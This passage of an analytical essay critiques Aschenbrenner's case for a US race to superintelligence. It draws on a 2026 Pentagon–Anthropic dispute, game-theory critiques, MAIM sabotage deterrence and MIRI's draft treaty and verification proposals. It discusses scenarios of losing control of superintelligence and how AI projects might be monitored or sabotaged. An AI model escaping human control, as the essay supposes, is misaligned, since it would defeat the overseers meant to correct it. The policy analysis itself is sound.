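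This is fiction, and its authors chose the endings, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote. The slowdown also works partly because they assumed alignment would be fairly tractable. The story is more useful for showing what a successful pause would require. A two-month lead would not have been long enough on its own, so the committee also needed the other labs' computing power and outside researchers. A sealed national security project might find it hard to bring those researchers in quickly.

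### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the closest real example of a developer telling American defense officials that its model isn't ready for something. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". That is close to what Futerman predicted, although Hegseth was writing about military use of AI and might weigh the risks of superintelligence differently.

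Hegseth also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

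Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He called their concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

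Before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

The department has a reasonable case for rejecting the limits. In a democracy, elected officials and the law decide how the military fights, rather than a company's terms of service. After Lin ruled against the government in August, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Lin did agree that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

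She found that the punishment was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The officials' reasoning was also poor. Their only written justification was a four-page memorandum, dated after Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In it, an official warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the company has no access to its models once the department has them, and the government later backed away from that argument. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

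Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, had called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the earlier hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

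Both sides therefore agreed that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. Anthropic saw this as a reason to keep Claude away from certain tasks, while the government and two judges saw it as a reason to distrust a supplier that sets limits.

Hegseth's remark about other vendors bears most directly on The Project. A government that buys from several labs can choose the least cautious one. Merging the labs would remove that option, which supports Aschenbrenner's case, but officials could still replace people inside the project whose warnings they disliked.

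The government's dispute with Anthropic is a single case, and it shows little about how the government would run an AGI project. Anthropic's limits concerned how the military used a finished model, and nobody was asking for a delay in training. Officials who reject a company's limits may still want alignment, because they need weapons that follow orders. The dispute was also unusually hostile, and Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

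Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI reportedly got the Pentagon to accept a "safety layer" in its own deal, though Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". The government later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, and in June it forced the company to withdraw its strongest models for 19 days, so it is willing to stop a company when it sees a danger itself. But if Aschenbrenner's dates are right, The Project would begin under the same president, whose term ends in January 2029, so the episode is more informative than a random example of how governments behave.

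Aschenbrenner relies on the courts as one of several checks, and they did act. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order. At the pace Aschenbrenner forecasts for the intelligence explosion, AI would advance by about 2.5 orders of magnitude in that time, half the way from AGI to superintelligence.

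## Does racing for a lead increase the dangers it is meant to guard against?

China's government would see the data centers for any American project going up and would have to decide how to respond. Aschenbrenner's plan depends heavily on that decision. Several critics accept most of what he says about the power of superintelligence and conclude from it that a race would be a mistake.

### Why Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty

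In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because of the military value of superintelligence. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. They might even find ways to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, such as tracking its submarines or sending in swarms of tiny drones. If the intelligence explosion was fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

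Under a treaty, each side would give up the chance of such an advantage and trust the other to do the same. But a government could secretly break the agreement, start its own intelligence explosion and dominate the rest before they caught up, which Aschenbrenner calls "breakout". He thinks the temptation to cheat, and the fear that others will, would destroy any agreement made during a close race. Governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also understand what they could gain by winning. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, even though he considers climate change a much easier problem.

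The United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the Cold War, but Aschenbrenner writes in a note that both kept thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated and built more could still expect to be destroyed in return. He thinks a world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness.

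Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. He says the United States took this approach with nuclear weapons and that no other path has been shown to work.

The nuclear history doesn't fit this very well. The United States was the only country with the bomb in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two superpowers jointly backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when five countries had nuclear weapons. Still, Soviet leaders in 1946 could expect to catch up, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes Chinese leaders would know they couldn't.

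### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses Aschenbrenner's premises to argue against his conclusion. Corin Katzke works at the research organization Convergence Analysis, and Futerman also wrote the criticism of the essays' national security framing. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, and ask what a race would be like under those conditions.

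A decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If AI strengthened armies gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or notice the danger and interfere early. The advantage would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because the leading country could not dominate a country that can still retaliate.

A Chinese government that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It could try to steal the model, and if it succeeded, the United States would lose the lead it had raced for. If American security prevented the theft, China would have reason to attack the data centers and chip factories before the system was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed small.

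Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- **China hasn't noticed what is at stake.** But then China isn't racing either, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- **The United States hides its progress.** It would have to conceal enormous data centers, their electricity use, their supply chains and the movements of researchers.
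- **China thinks it might win.** It would then have a reason to keep racing instead of attacking, but only if the race was very close.

The last condition weakens the alignment argument most. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years so that the United States can pause for a few months to work on safety. But a rival that knew it was two years behind would have little reason to keep competing and a strong reason to attack. If the race were close enough to prevent an attack, the United States would have no time for safety work.

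Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer just as China learned that it had lost. Chinese leaders would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it without consequences.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if the system brings a decisive military advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. Losing control would do more harm, because the system could defeat any army. It would also be more likely, because only very rapid progress could put one system that far ahead of every army and every other AI, and alignment methods might stop working after such a jump. Aschenbrenner describes the intelligence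 explosion in much the same way, but he takes its speed as a reason to secure a lead, while Katzke and Futerman take it as a reason not to start.

### Would a rival attack?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose racing, but they are less sure that it would lead to war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they find it hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over work that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not stop the program.

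They don't rule it out, though. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion under way. AI capability is harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, so each side might misjudge who was stronger. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

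The only direct evidence comes from simulations. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), saw milder results in two other exercises, where the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, slowing both projects without stopping either. This evidence is weak because the players don't face the real consequences of war.

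### When is racing rational?

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows that racing can make sense. Suppose American officials believe there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of superintelligence if the United States builds it. If the United States doesn't, they see a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the United States. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they will build it.

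This conclusion is easy to overturn. The example leaves out war, and even if the 10% figure is right, a chance of ruinous war above about 11% would push the total risk of racing past 20%. The example also treats China's behavior as fixed. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make restraint the better choice, even though China might still cheat.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

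The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* is confusing, because game theorists usually list the row player's payoff first. Read that way, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 2 and the racer gets 0. Restraint would then be the best choice in every case, and there would be no dilemma. The numbers match Katzke and Futerman's description only if the column player's payoff comes first. Here is the same game in the usual order, with the American payoff first:

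| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even verification that is far from perfect could be good enough.

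That figure is so low because racing alone is worth only 2. The chance of Chinese restraint that the United States would need rises quickly as the prize for winning alone gets bigger:

| Value of racing alone | Chance of Chinese restraint needed |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | Racing is better even if China is certain to hold back |

Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. He thinks a superintelligence in democratic hands would remove the threat from dictators and let the United States set safety rules for everyone. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the winner would gain these benefits, because it would have to avoid a war, keep control of the system, and then remain a democracy even though a handful of people had overwhelming power.

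The result also depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. If that outcome scored −8 instead of 0, the United States would need to think Chinese restraint was at least 53% likely before holding back. An official who believed that a Chinese victory would end American freedom would ask for much better verification than an 11% threshold would require.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the added risks of war, misuse and loss of control, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

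On their revised numbers, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the other side races. They ask readers to rely more on the order of the payoffs than on the exact figures, but the order itself causes this problem. Their case therefore depends on racing by one side making the other more likely to race. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that China will hold back if the United States races. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and restraint is better if it would raise the chance that China holds back above 47%.

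Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also respond to Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout. They suggest that a country at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead would gain little, and a treaty would be much more stable than Aschenbrenner thinks.

In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had started. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Rendall and his co-authors wrote in October 2026 that China still didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of their strongest models that December. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China would make an extraordinary effort "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI. A trillion-dollar American project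 to build AGI first could convince them of its importance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to interfere with one another's projects and want to use that interference to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the United States and China deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers and to wider hostilities.

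Hendrycks's example of a project worth sabotaging is one in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. This is the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes, so under MAIM the central step of his plan would be a target for sabotage.

Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival had reached that point. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. According to Abecassis, a company can approach full automation in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. By the time the company crossed the red line, there might be little time to respond.

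Events at Anthropic support this criticism. Even with the company's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up, and a METR researcher disagreed with Anthropic over whether current models had already met the company's threshold. A Chinese intelligence officer would have to make the same judgment from outside the company.

Abecassis also thinks sabotage can delay a project but probably not stop it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a country that halts its program ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage. A government therefore has little to lose by continuing, unless its rivals threaten to attack something besides the AI project,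 and such threats could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails, partly because the victim may not know who attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information and the risk of escalation come with any race to superintelligence. Their proposal adds warnings, talks and inspections to conflicts that would happen anyway. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, but no rival has taken down the power grid. They think an automated research effort would need months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for others to act, and that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

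Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their proposal doesn't create the danger of escalation, but that is a better argument against racing than for the claim that threats would keep the peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary at best, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centers. They also worry that AI projects could become so secure that missiles would be the only way left to threaten them.

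Aschenbrenner's security plan would push rivals in that direction. Isolated data centers and strict secrecy would make it harder for China to steal the weights, but also to see how far the Americans had got or quietly slow them down. Hendrycks and Khoja want each side's projects to stay visible and vulnerable to the other, and warn that a hidden, heavily defended race would invite panic. The United States would have to choose between protecting its lead and reassuring China.

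### Refusing to race

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, attacked the idea of a democratic coalition winning the AI race. He mainly criticized Amodei's proposal that democracies scale up quickly, gain military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that give up competing with them. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar coalition, but with a government project at its center.

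Tegmark calls the competition to build AGI first a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race at least comes out ahead, but if the first AGI escapes human control, both sides lose. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling it. He said that companies claiming to have a secret plan were lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner to know how to keep control.

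He proposes that governments encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Jet engine makers have to show that the failure rate is below 0.0001% an hour, and AGI developers would have to provide a similar figure. Nobody can do that yet, so AGI would stay off the market, and the standards would also restrict its development. The United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

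This plan needs a clear line between tools and AGI, which has become harder to draw. The general-purpose agents that companies sell for writing code also speed up the companies' own research. A government that believed it could control AGI would still be tempted to ignore the standards, so Tegmark has to persuade both governments to share his pessimism. Katzke and Futerman don't need to do this, because the risk of war would remain even if alignment were easy. Their argument is therefore the stronger reply to Aschenbrenner, who is fairly optimistic about alignment.

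### MIRI's proposed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted the most detailed alternative. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and stop dangerous AI development until it could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

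The treaty would work mainly through chips, which are easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC needs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main limits, measured in arithmetic operations and in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one can estimate how long the largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 chips, would take to reach each limit.

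| Activity | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it | About a week |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | About ten weeks |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | About two years |
| Owning more than 16 chips in one cluster | The chips must move to a monitored site | |

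The ceiling is less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each monitored run. The two governments would sit on a council that decides by consensus. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and help dismantle its capacity to build superintelligence. If a country or company was building superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes.

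Aschenbrenner would probably raise breakout again. A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the effective compute of the largest permitted training run would grow tenfold every two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. But such research is much easier to hide than a data center, and the proposed checks depend on interviews, auditors inside organizations and protection for whistleblowers.

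MIRI's answer is to reach an agreement before cheating on it becomes easy. An agreement is stable if cheating takes longer than catching and stopping the cheater. Cheating might take years when there are few chips outside monitored sites and no automated researchers, but only months during an intelligence explosion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. On their view, Aschenbrenner would offer his deal when it would be hardest to enforce.

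Countries that stayed out of a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would be a smaller problem than they seem. MIRI expects that the coalition could keep advanced chips from almost all of them, and that existing chips would wear out. China has to join because it is the only country trying to build the whole chip supply chain for itself.

Aschenbrenner's other likely reply is that neither government would sign a treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI hopes that a crisis or near miss will create it quickly, but Aschenbrenner expects a similar shock to produce The Project. The outcome might depend on what officials feared most. They would race if they mainly feared that China would get superintelligence first, but if they feared that nobody could control it, they would see less value in racing alone and much more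 in a treaty.

A joint pause would also avoid the disadvantage of stopping alone. If both countries stop for six months, the United States keeps whatever lead it had, and alignment researchers still gain the six months.

### Could anyone check?

A joint pause is useful only if each side can tell that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control treaties are rare. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but a government won't give them access that would reveal its military secrets. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon isn't part of the wider economy.

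Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would meet both conditions, because they would need the largest data centers and nobody would yet be using the result. In 2026 this looks too optimistic, because companies train their commercial models in the largest data centers and the same models do AI research. Scher's draft treaty would ban all large training runs, which avoids the need to tell commercial projects from superintelligence projects, but countries that joined would have to give up much more. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he still acknowledged how hard it is to verify compliance and to separate benign AI from dangerous AI.

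Satellites can do part of the job. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia without China's help, but their range was wide, and the images couldn't show what the chips were doing. A government with spies and better satellites could learn more, but it would probably still need inspectors to tell whether a site was training a new model or serving customers.

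MIRI would let inspectors review code and data inside the secure facility, under supervision and with records of what they looked at. This would mean letting Chinese inspectors see the algorithmic secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. MIRI would also have countries develop better ways to monitor chip use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI prefers to start by building an "Off Switch", its term for the technology, laws and institutions that would let countries stop together later. Governments could start on that without agreeing about the danger, and it would make a later pause much more realistic.

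### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to anything like this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced that the two would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

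Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke describes the two sides' accounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's November report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is a written precedent for nuclear weapons, since President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them, and the White House published the statement.

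Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists basic questions the dialogue still has to settle: who should take part, how to treat open-source models, whether China should have access to American models, and how the talks relate to chip export controls. An earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 suffered because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

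The two countries are still at an early stage of the path to a treaty that MIRI suggests. They would start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, make regular disclosures about powerful systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits that each could verify only after those steps. The incident channel could become one of the secure channels. Neither government has announced inspections, advance notice of large runs or limits on training, so if one paused now, it couldn't know whether the other had too.
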